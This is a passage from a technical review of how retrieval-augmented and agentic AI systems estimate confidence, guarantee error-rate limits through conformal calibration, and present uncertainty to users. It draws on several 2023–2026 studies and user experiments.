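A version that also included attention to the question and the system's instructions did better, with an AUROC of up to 0.82. But Geissler and colleagues advise against it because they suspect that the classifier learned shortcuts, for example that answers to finance questions tend to be wrong. If so, it could mislead people about whether the passages support an answer.

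Their caution is reasonable if the aim is to check the use of evidence. But an operator who only wants to find wrong answers may find it useful to know that finance questions are risky. Such shortcuts should also fail on unfamiliar subjects, yet the version with the extra attention kept its advantage on the other groups and often increased it. Part of the gain may therefore come from something more general than the subject of the question.

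The classifier adds almost no computation, because the model calculates the attention weights anyway. But the operator must be able to read those weights, which rules out most commercial models.

### Comparing the answer with and without its evidence

Binz, Soudani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, also trained a second model, but gave it the effect of removing the evidence. They worked with systems that receive an image as well as a question and retrieved text. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a bird and asks where it is commonly found, and the system answers "Canary Islands". Their method, LeMUQ, calculates the probability of those same words four times:

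1. With the image and the retrieved text
2. With the retrieved text but not the image
3. With the image but not the retrieved text
4. With only the question

If the answer is likely only when the retrieved text is present, the model probably took it from that text. If the answer is just as likely without the image, the model may not have used the image. A single probability would not show these differences. LeMUQ therefore passes all four sets of token probabilities, along with the question, the retrieved text and the answer, to a small language model trained on labelled examples to predict whether the answer is correct.

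LeMUQ reached an average AUROC of 0.88 across two datasets and several models and retrievers, 3.8% better than earlier methods. In those tests, it was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, with the same retriever and main model. When Binz and colleagues changed one of these at a time, LeMUQ kept most of its advantage with a different retriever and generally stayed ahead on a different dataset, but the results were mixed with a different main model. An operator who upgrades the main model would therefore need to recheck the score and probably retrain it.

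LeMUQ processes the existing answer three more times but doesn't generate new ones. The system has to calculate the probability of a fixed answer under a changed prompt, which is easy with an open model but often impossible with a commercial one. The four probabilities show where an answer came from, not whether the source is true. The trained scorer can learn which patterns tend to go with errors, but a convincing false page may produce the same pattern as a reliable one.

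### Confidence during an agent's run

Methods that repeat a run are harder to use with agents. Ten samples at each of 50 steps would require 500 generations, and an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file cannot simply try again. Operators therefore tend to use signals that require little extra computation, such as the confidence the agent states as it works.

Lin and colleagues compared several of these signals on 300 HotpotQA questions. At each step, an agent based on Qwen 2.5 32B could search for a page or give its final answer. It also stated its confidence in that step and its estimate that the final answer would be right. One alternative multiplied the step confidences together, so three steps at 90% gave 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. The simplest baseline used nothing but the step number. The results over all steps were:

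| Score | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated chance of a correct final answer | 0.125 | 0.591 |
| The same score after recalibration | 0.028 | 0.588 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.630 |
| Step number only | 0.046 | 0.562 |

None of these scores is good at picking out wrong answers. The agent's stated probability of success ranked the runs only slightly better than the step number did, and with 300 questions that difference could be due to chance.

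Recalibration used marked runs (finished runs with known outcomes) to convert each stated probability into the observed success rate, while keeping the scores in the same order. It removed most of the average calibration error but did not improve the ranking, and using more marked runs did not raise the AUROC. Calibration improved in about three quarters of trials with as few as 25 marked runs, and in almost all trials with 200. An operator can therefore correct systematic overconfidence with few marked runs, but needs a better signal to separate right answers from wrong ones.

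Before recalibration, the agent's stated chance of success was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Recalibration reduced the early error but left the late one nearly unchanged, and the average did not show these large errors at particular steps. A system that uses the score to decide whether to release a final answer depends mostly on the late estimates.

On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often than Qwen (72% versus 66%), but its calibration error was twice as high, at 0.248. However, Gemini's stated confidence ranked the runs significantly better than the step number did.

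The opposite happened in a simulated household where agents carried out tasks with a limit of 50 steps. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.293, so it tended to be higher in runs that failed. Using the step number as the predictor gave an AUROC of 0.768, because successful runs usually ended early and failing ones continued towards the limit. Recalibration brought the calibration error below 0.001, but only by giving nearly every run the same probability. These tasks did not involve document retrieval, so the results are weak evidence about RAG answers. They do show why a new confidence score should have to beat a simple baseline.

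### How do the estimators compare?

The main differences are in what access a method needs, how much work it adds, and whether it depends on training data:

| Method | Access needed | Extra work per answer | Reported result | Unfamiliar data or models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual prompts (Chen and colleagues) | Text only | Two or three model calls | AUROC 0.63–0.72, calculated from keep-or-discard decisions | No training, but results varied by model and dataset |
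| Vote of three answers (Ren and colleagues) | Text only | Three model calls | ECE 0.055–0.196 with GPT-3.5 | No training; higher ECE on real users' questions than on artificial ones |
| Passage utility | Passages, and marked answers for training | Five runs of a small network | Roughly matches or beats sampling | Separate training for each model and task |
| R2C | Control of the search steps | Three to ten partial reruns | AUROC 0.82 | No training; similar results with two other models |
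| Attention classifier (Geissler and colleagues) | Internal attention weights | Almost none | AUROC up to 0.77 for consistency with the context | AUROC fell by up to 16% on other dataset groups |
| LeMUQ (Binz and colleagues) | Token probabilities under changed prompts | Three more passes over the answer, plus a small model | AUROC 0.88 | Held up with new retrievers; mixed with new main models |
| Stated confidence (Lin and colleagues) | Text only | One extra line per step | AUROC 0.59 on HotpotQA | Ranged from useful to misleading |

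The values in the AUROC column cannot be used to rank the methods. LeMUQ's 0.88 and R2C's 0.82 come from different models answering different kinds of questions, one with images and the other without. Geissler and colleagues' 0.77 concerns consistency with the context, so a classifier could do well on that test and still miss every error caused by a false document. Lin and colleagues' figures include estimates from early steps, when the agent had seen little evidence, whereas R2C scores only the final answer.

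The performance of P(true) depends heavily on the test conditions, so an operator can't assume that a result from one system will hold for another. P(true) came second in the R2C comparison, with an average AUROC of 0.767, but in the *NOVA* study a score of the same type did worse than guessing with Llama 3.1 8B.

The calibration figures are also hard to compare. Ren and colleagues measured confidence that can take only three values, on questions their system mostly answered correctly, while Lin and colleagues measured it at every step of a run. R2C's score is a share of matching answers, and the AUROC results do not show that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The operator would have to check this on answers marked right or wrong, and could then recalibrate the score as Lin and colleagues did.

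Comparisons within a study are much stronger. R2C beat repeated sampling on the same questions, while counterfactual prompts gave ChatGPT little or no improvement over a single prompt that allowed it to reply "Unknown". An operator using a commercial model could reasonably start with that simple prompt, mark a few hundred answers, and adopt a more elaborate method only if it releases fewer wrong answers at the same coverage. For multi-step search, R2C is the most promising of these methods if the operator can control the individual steps and afford at least three more runs. With an open model and a stable set of documents, a trained scorer may be cheaper, but the operator should test it again after any change to the model or the mix of questions.

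## Can a limit on the error rate be guaranteed?

An operator can guarantee a limit on the error rate, but only on average and only for new questions that resemble examples someone has already marked. Conformal prediction and related risk-control methods do this by turning a confidence score into a threshold with a proven bound on error. The score doesn't have to be well calibrated. The bound holds even with a poor score, but the system then has to withhold more answers or offer longer lists of candidates.

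### From marked examples to a threshold

Suppose an operator wants prediction sets for multiple-choice questions that contain the correct option 90% of the time. The operator collects questions with known answers (the calibration set), runs the system on them and gives each one a score. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct option, so a high score means that the model did badly. The threshold is

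τ = the k-th smallest score, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here n is the number of examples, α is the permitted failure rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, the set includes every option that scores τ or less. With 99 examples and α = 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. The prediction sets in *URAG* work in much the same way.

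If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 examples, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct option. This guarantee holds for any model, but only if the examples and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

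Stricter targets need more examples. With eight examples and α = 10%, k would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so the set has to include every option. The minimum is nine examples for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

### How many answers must someone check?

A prediction set can meet its target even if the system's top answer is often wrong. An operator who releases one answer per question instead needs a limit on selective risk, set according to the consequences of errors and referrals.

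In the simplest case, the operator has already fixed the release rule and tests it on a sample in which every released answer is correct. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in m released answers would be 0.99 to the power m, which is just over 5% for 298 answers and just under 5% for 299. An operator who wants to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of released answers are wrong therefore needs at least 299 released test answers without an error. If the system releases 60% of its answers, the test needs about 500 questions.

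When the sample contains errors, the operator looks for the highest error rate that could still plausibly have produced so few of them:

upper limit = the largest R for which Pr(Binomial(m, R) ≤ w) ≥ δ

Here w is the number of wrong answers among the m released, and δ is the accepted chance of a mistaken guarantee, 5% in this example. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. It gives the following sample sizes at 95% confidence:

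| Limit on the error rate | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 answers | 93 answers | 124 answers |
| 1% | 299 answers | 473 answers | 628 answers |

A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 answers without an error. These are minimum figures, and a good system can easily fail the test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, would give 299 answers without an error only 22% of the time. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.1% would fail this 299-answer test about one time in four.

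Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler upper limit, which is the observed error rate plus √(ln(1/δ) / 2m). This limit is valid but very cautious when errors are rare. A 1% limit would require 14,979 answers without an error.

### Choosing which answers to release

In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues use these upper limits to choose a confidence threshold. For each candidate threshold, they count how many answers from a marked set it would release and how many of those are wrong. They then calculate the upper limit for each threshold and keep the loosest one whose limit is within the target.

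Trying many thresholds on the same answers creates a risk that one may pass by luck. A simple correction for 20 thresholds divides the 5% by 20, which raises the requirement for a 1% limit from 299 error-free answers to 597. Wang and colleagues argue that they can avoid such corrections because the error rate normally rises as the threshold loosens, but that rise isn't certain. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) starts from the strictest threshold, loosens it step by step and stops at the first failure. This method is valid even if the error rate doesn't always rise as the threshold loosens.

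*COIN* works with any system that produces an answer and an uncertainty score, although its text experiments did not involve retrieval. In a test of Qwen 2.5 14B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, it kept 85% of the correct answers at a 15% limit, and on average 14.2% of the released answers were wrong. At a 19% limit it kept every correct answer, but only because the model's error rate before filtering, about 16.5%, was already below the limit. When Wang and colleagues used a tenth of the data for calibration instead of half, the average error rate at the 15% limit fell to 13.1%, because less calibration data provides weaker evidence and so requires a stricter threshold.

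One comparison by Wang and colleagues is misleading. On CommonsenseQA with a 25% limit, Vicuna 13B appears to keep 92% of its correct answers under Hoeffding's formula and 79% under Clopper–Pearson. Hoeffding's formula is looser, so it cannot keep more answers from the same data. The discrepancy comes from the scoring. Wang and colleagues gave a trial a score of zero if its test error rate exceeded the limit, which happened more often with the Clopper–Pearson thresholds because they come closer to the limit.

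### A correct answer somewhere in the set

Li, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *TRAQ*, divide the permitted failure rate between the retriever and the model. To allow 10% in total, the system might allow 5% for each:

1. Using questions with a marked best passage, it sets a threshold for the matching score that keeps the best passage 95% of the time.
2. For each passage it keeps, it samples 30 answers and groups those with the same meaning. A second threshold, on each group's share of the 30, keeps the correct answer 95% of the time when the model has the best passage.
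3. It combines the groups from all the passages and removes duplicates.

Each stage fails at most 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 10%, whether or not the failures tend to occur together. The final set therefore contains a correct answer at least 90% of the time. This takes a lot of computation, because the retriever typically kept about 15 passages and the system had to generate about 450 answers per question.

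The sets are also long. With GPT-3.5, they contained the following average numbers of distinct answers:

| Questions | 50% target | 80% target | 90% target | 90% target, stricter version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 2.5 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 16.3 |
| Natural Questions | 3.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 16.7 |
| SQuAD | 3.6 | 6.2 | 12.6 | 21.3 |

The ordinary guarantee averages over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected, so an unlucky set could give a success rate below 90%. The stricter version gives 90% confidence that the operator's own set will give a success rate of at least 90%.

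One test question asked who played in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland. Standard RAG missed the correct answer, James Mason. TRAQ's set included him, along with Lady Gaga, Sid Luft, Danny Kaye and Judy Garland. Someone who knows a little about films could pick out the right name, but the set gives little help to a user who relies on the system for the answer.

The guarantee also requires that the best passage be among the top 20 results and that the model produce a correct answer at least once in its 30 samples. Li and colleagues tested only questions that met both conditions, 1,000 from each dataset. If 20% of users' questions failed these conditions and their answer sets never contained a correct answer, the success rate could fall from 90% to 72%. Li and colleagues suggest adding "I do not know" to the set when the model cannot answer.

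### Removing doubtful claims

For longer answers, Feng and colleagues introduced Conformal-RAG in 2025. It splits an answer into separate claims and deletes those with weak support in the retrieved passages. As Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe it, each claim's score comes from the passage that gives the highest value of

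similarity of passage to question × similarity of passage to claim

with negative values set to zero. If a passage has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.9 to the claim, the claim scores 0.72.

To calibrate the filter, someone marks every claim in a set of answers as supported or unsupported. The operator records the highest score among the unsupported claims in each answer and applies the quantile formula to those scores. For a 90% target, at least 90% of new answers should contain no unsupported claim after filtering.

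Similarity is a crude test of support, because a claim can closely resemble a passage that contradicts it. The guarantee still holds, since the calibration answers contain such claims too. But these claims raise the threshold, so the filter deletes many good claims along with the bad ones.

Rehman and Yeh tested the filter on systems that search up to three times, using each round of results to write the next query. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of the answers were fully supported. With a 95% target, the rate rose to 96% to 97%, but the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims. Most answers had no claims left after filtering, and these counted as fully supported.

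In a follow-up, Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, let a model decide when to search again, and included the newer GPT-6 Luna. Some of the results from the two studies at the 95% target are:

| Retrieval | Model | Questions | Claims kept | Answers with any content | Of those, fully supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One search | Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 11% | 21% | 89% |
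| Up to three searches | Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 8% | 22% | 91% |
| Up to three searches | GPT-4o mini | Natural Questions | 4% | 10% | 72% |
| Up to three searches | GPT-4o mini | TriviaQA | 31% | 48% | 95% |
| Model decides | GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 11% | 17% | 89% |
| Model decides | GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 43% | 51% | 96% |

On Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini met the 95% target because 96% of its responses were fully supported, but that figure counts empty responses as supported, and about 90% of the responses were empty. More than a quarter of the non-empty responses still contained an unsupported claim. Raising the target from 90% to 95% cut the share of non-empty responses from 32% to 10% without making them more reliable.

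Repeated searching does not seem to be the main cause of the loss. For Llama on HotpotQA, the filter removed about as much content after one search as after up to three. The small calibration sets probably contributed. Rehman and Yeh had 60 questions per dataset and used 30 at a time for calibration. At a 95% target, k is then 30, so the threshold equals the highest score of any unsupported claim in the calibration sample, and one odd claim can make the filter remove most of the content. A calibration set of several hundred answers would give a less extreme threshold.

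The score compares each passage with the query that found it. When the model chooses its own searches, that query may differ from the user's question, so an irrelevant claim can score highly if its passage closely matches a misguided follow-up query.

A better way of scoring claims could save more of the content. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) compared scoring methods and found that small entailment models consistently beat confidence scores from language models while using a fraction of the computation. It also recommends reporting how many answers still have content after filtering, since the headline rate can look good even when few do.

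### Choosing between memory and retrieval

*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) guarantees a limit on the error rate for a system that retrieves documents only when the model is too uncertain without them. The model first answers alone, and the system releases that answer if the model's uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise, the system retrieves documents and the model answers again. If the new answer's uncertainty is above a second threshold, the system abstains.

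The two thresholds have to work together, so Jia and colleagues test them in pairs. For each pair, they calculate how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit. If a pair releases 500 answers with 35 wrong and the limit is 10%, that probability is about 1%, which is good evidence that the pair's true error rate is below the limit. Their method divides a total 10% chance of a mistaken guarantee among the pairs. When a pair passes, the method transfers its share to slightly looser pairs. The system then uses the passing pair that releases the most answers.

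Jia and colleagues tested eight small and mid-sized open models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers of correct answers released were:

| Questions and error limit | Model alone | Always with retrieval | BalanceRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, 11% | 1,780 | 2,036 | 2,288 |
| TriviaQA, 15% | 2,218 | 2,652 | 2,727 |
| SQuAD v2, 11% | No safe threshold | 1,803 | 1,784 |
| Natural Questions, 15% | 158 | 734 | 709 |

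The average error rate stayed below the limit in all four cases. The cascade released more correct answers than always searching did on TriviaQA, where the model already knew many of the answers. On the other two datasets it did slightly worse, but it needed fewer searches. Jia and colleagues don't count the computation needed to measure uncertainty in the savings they report.

An operator can also cap how often the system searches, but in the published figures the cap seems to count only searches that led to a released answer. With Llama 3.2 3B and a 20% cap, the model alone answered 53% of the questions, and the system released answers to another 13% after a search. It also searched before abstaining on the remaining 34%, so it searched for about 47% of the questions in total.

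### Does retrieval provably lower the risk?

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) calculates an upper limit on "generation risk" and proves that retrieval is likely to lower that limit. The proof covers a single-layer model, much simpler than any in use, in which each retrieved example is reduced to one token. It also requires a retriever that does better than chance and a large enough collection. Some such conditions are unavoidable because retrieval can reduce accuracy. In *URAG*, plain RAG made a small model less accurate on medical claims.

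Their measure of risk is 1 minus ROUGE-L, which scores how much of a reference text's word sequence appears in the output. This is a poor measure of truth, because an answer with one wrong date can share nearly all its words with the reference and get a low risk score, while a correct answer in different words gets a high one.

Kang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on four writing tasks, such as composing email subject lines and turning data into sentences. The system retrieved solved examples of similar tasks from a collection of more than six million documents. The limits calculated at 90% confidence stayed above the observed risks and fell as the system retrieved more examples. This is decent evidence that similar examples help a model write in the expected form, but not that retrieved documents make factual answers more likely to be true.

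### When the target is out of reach

Some targets are impossible without many refusals, whichever method the operator uses. If a system is wrong on a share μ of all questions and the operator allows an error rate of α among released answers, the system must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions. The formula describes the ideal case in which every withheld answer is wrong. In the earlier worked example, the average error rate was 5%, so a 1% limit requires withholding at least 4% of the answers. That system could separate easy questions from hard ones but couldn't tell which hard answers were wrong, so it would have to withhold about 17%.

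Kotte tested how often a guarantee is possible in practice, using six open models on question answering, classification and the extraction of names and data from text. None of the tasks involved retrieval. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit, with limits of up to 20%, the best of three methods found a safe threshold in 80, or 11%. Most failures occurred because the models had high error rates. On Natural Questions the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so a 10% limit would have required them to abstain on at least 78% of questions. When extracting data in a fixed format, they were wrong about 3% of the time, and the guarantee required no abstention.

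Retrieval can therefore make a guarantee practical by reducing the error rate before calibration. The operator can estimate μ from a few hundred marked answers to check whether a target is realistic before building anything else.

### Averages and groups

A guaranteed limit on the overall error rate can be met even when the error rate in one group is high. The system in the worked example would meet a 5% limit while releasing every answer, although nearly a quarter of its answers to hard questions were wrong. If the hard questions mostly came from people with complicated benefit claims, those people would receive almost all of the wrong answers.

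Operators can calibrate each group separately, but this takes more marked answers. A 1% limit for each of ten groups requires at least 299 error-free answers per group, or 2,990 in total. Being 95% confident that all ten limits hold at once requires 528 per group. If one group asks only 1% of the questions, collecting 528 released answers from it takes at least 52,800 questions overall. Groups too small for this can share a threshold with similar groups, but then the guarantee covers only their combined average.

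Even separate calibration for each group gives no guarantee for an individual answer. Two people in the same group can face very different risks if one asks a routine question and the other an unusual one.

### Who marked the examples?

The guarantee limits only the errors that the grader can recognise. If a grader overlooks a third of the wrong answers, a certified limit of 1% allows a true error rate of up to 1.5%. More examples would not help, because the grader would make the same kind of mistakes on them.

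Researchers often use automatic graders that accept rough matches. TRAQ's tests counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference was above 0.3. By that rule, "12 March 2021" matches "14 March 2021", because two of the three words agree. *COIN* and *BalanceRAG* compare meaning instead, with a similarity cut-off of 0.7, although both also tried other graders. In the two studies by Rehman and Yeh, the model that generated the claims also judged whether the evidence supported them, so it could miss the same error at both steps.

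Similar doubts apply to guarantees about retrieval. In *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) filtered retrieved text to keep a chosen share of the relevant snippets. On one news collection, they met a 90% target while removing 35% to 58% of the text, and answer quality improved slightly. But Llama 3.3 70B labeled the snippets for relevance, and people reviewed only a tenth of its labels. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on consistent labels.

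Relevant or supporting evidence may also be false. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes a system that returns one set of passages that support a claim and another that contradict it, so a reader can see when sources disagree. One claim was that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. Two versions of the same Wikipedia paragraph gave 40,625 and 40,627, and the system put one in each set. The guarantee covers only the presence of valid evidence in the sets, and only if the retriever found some, so it doesn't establish which figure is right.

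### When users, documents or models change

A threshold calibrated in spring may be wrong by autumn if people ask about a new law, editors replace pages or a supplier updates the model. Geissler and colleagues found that their conformal filter for passages improved answers by up to 6% on some datasets, but they warn that the guarantee doesn't hold in general, because it requires exchangeability, which depends on how the retriever is set up.

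To measure the effect of a change in the data, Jenkins and Cardei calibrated their evidence sets on 2,000 claims from VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia revisions. The sets met their targets on new VitaminC claims but fell short by up to 12.7 percentage points on FEVER, another fact-checking dataset. Recalibrating separately by group closed much of the gap for supporting evidence. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* likewise found that claim filters were not robust to new kinds of questions or to distracting text.

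An operator can allow for change by using a limit from Kang and colleagues, which still holds if the new questions differ from the old ones by no more than a chosen amount. They measure the difference by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. In the worked example, doubling the share of hard questions raises the average error rate to 9.75% and corresponds to a distance of about 0.16. For that distance, their formula would give a limit of about 19% even with unlimited calibration data, because it has to allow for the worst change of that size. The operator must choose the distance before seeing how the questions change.

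Recalibration is the more direct remedy, and Jia and colleagues recommend it whenever the questions, documents or model change substantially. Recalibrating for a 1% limit requires at least 299 newly marked answers each time, which is feasible for a yearly model upgrade but not for a document collection that changes every day.

Between recalibrations, staff can regularly check a sample of answers. Suppose they check 100 released answers a week and raise an alarm if at least four are wrong. If the error rate jumps from 1% to 5%, they have about a 74% chance of raising the alarm in the first week. If the rate stays at 1%, a false alarm occurs in about 2% of weeks, but the chance of at least one over a year is roughly 60%. Staff therefore need a method that accounts for the repeated checks.

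One such method treats the evidence as a series of bets. Kotte uses it for calibration, and a related version for monitoring. The stake starts at 1, and each bet is that the error rate is below the limit. With a 10% limit and the largest bet Kotte allows, each correct answer multiplies the stake by 1.05 and each wrong one by 0.55. If the true error rate is 10% or more, the stake has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, however often someone checks it. Reaching 10 takes about 48 correct answers in a row, and each wrong answer cancels the gain from about 12 correct ones.

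Kotte tried several ways of handling change by calibrating on one dataset and testing on another, with a 10% error limit. A fixed threshold broke the limit in 14 of 16 tests. So did a method that adjusts the threshold after each answer, at all seven adjustment speeds. The tests were harsh. The models were wrong on at least 40% of the new questions, so any method would have had to abstain on at least a third of them to meet the limit. The published adjustment rule also appears to work backwards. After too many errors, it lowers the confidence an answer needs to be released, which would release more answers. If the experiments followed the printed rule, they provide little evidence about adaptive thresholds in general.

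The monitor kept the error rate within the limit in all 16 tests. It releases answers only while recent evidence shows that the error rate is low enough, and it released 65% to 97% of answers on easier tasks where the limit was achievable. However, it needs feedback on whether each answer was right, including the answers it withheld.

Kotte also proved that no method can guarantee the limit under arbitrary change if it learns only from released answers. Such a method has to release answers to find out whether conditions have changed, and by then the error rate may already be too high. Relying on user complaints has this weakness because users can only complain about answers they receive. An operator who wants the stronger guarantee needs staff or a reliable automatic checker to mark withheld answers as well, and must pay for that work as long as the service runs.

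## Does showing uncertainty to users reduce harm?

Showing uncertainty can lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, but in experiments the benefit has been modest and depended heavily on the wording. An operator who knows an answer is doubtful can withhold it, send it to a person for checking, or release it marked as uncertain. The last two work only if people respond sensibly. The experiments below mostly tested members of the public on quiz-like questions, so they show how people judge answers, not how much harm they avoid.

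### What readers think the model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. They calculated the models' confidence from internal probabilities, which users normally don't see. The 301 participants each read 40 answers, with the model's explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini.

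On multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong that the explanations did not convey.

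In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and included phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them spot errors. A RAG system that adds more detail from its documents could likewise seem more reliable because its answers are longer.

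Steyvers and colleagues then simulated honest wording by keeping only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers were no more accurate, because most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. Across the multiple-choice tests, people who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning is therefore more useful if it comes with a better source, such as an official page or a phone number.

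### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links, and everyone could also search the web. The engine was wrong on half of the questions. In two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which the researchers assigned at random. The results were:

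| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Final answers correct | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but…") | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but…") | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by nine points. The averages imply that people accepted roughly two thirds of the wrong answers when they saw no hedges and about half when they saw first-person hedges. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

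Because the hedges were random, they gave no information about which answers were wrong, so the improvement must have come from greater caution. This caution seems to have applied to every answer, since accuracy in the first-person group was about the same on hedged answers (76%) as on the others (74%). Being more careful with every answer helps when half of them are wrong, but would help much less with a system that is right 95% of the time. Even with hedges, participants did no better than the group without AI, who searched the web for nearly every question and took less time.

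Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on answers beginning "I know it's" 100% of the time. The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's", although many people would use those two phrases interchangeably. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so each figure is imprecise. Still, an operator who leaves the wording of hedges to the model has little control over how people will read them.

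### Labels, percentages and highlighted words

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, sources, sources with hedged or confident wording, or nothing extra.

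Showing signs of high confidence, such as "85%", instead of low confidence, such as "30%", raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, a small difference for such a large change in stated confidence. The researchers found no evidence that the effect was weaker for wrong answers, so a high score probably made the dangerous dose look more accurate too.

After participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between indicator types disappeared. However, average trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence.

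In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that people disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how well the answer agreed with the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. In a RAG system, these interpretations confuse whether an answer is correct with whether it is faithful to the source. A label such as "about 85 in 100 answers like this are correct" would be clearer, provided the operator has checked that it is true.

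More detailed displays have not clearly worked better. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Participants could open links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw a single score, a score for each step of the reasoning, or the uncertain words highlighted in red:

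| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting made people agree with the AI more often overall. People who saw scores for each step checked less. They opened links on 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without scores, and did fewer web searches. One of them did not check because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information. The researchers did not select answers with good uncertainty scores, because real models are often overconfident when they are wrong. Better scores might have helped more.

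### Do people open the citations?

RAG answers usually include citations, which let readers check an answer but can also make it look already checked. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, and others got random links taken from other people's questions.

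Citations raised trust, but five citations raised it no more than one did. Participants could hover over a link to see its web address, yet they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (about 10%), and they may have read the linked page for even fewer.

People trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones. When they had looked at the random links, they rated the answers 7.55 out of 10 on average, about the same as answers without citations (7.73). Checking a bad citation may therefore remove the extra trust it creates. But people who were already sceptical may have been more likely to check, so the lower ratings don't prove that checking reduced trust. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations increased trust, but the reported comparisons don't clearly establish this. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites separate evidence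 that citations can raise trust when they only weakly support the answer.

People also overstate how much they check. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants opened a link for 31% to 35% of the answers but said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72%. Some may have read only the titles of the links. One wrote that if a title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right. In a survey of 1,000 AI users by Warren and colleagues, 95% said they sometimes verified answers, but this probably overstates how often they read a source carefully.

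A random link is also easier to recognise as useless than the citations that cause most trouble in RAG, such as a real case cited for the opposite of what the court held. To catch that mistake, the reader has to find and understand the relevant passage.

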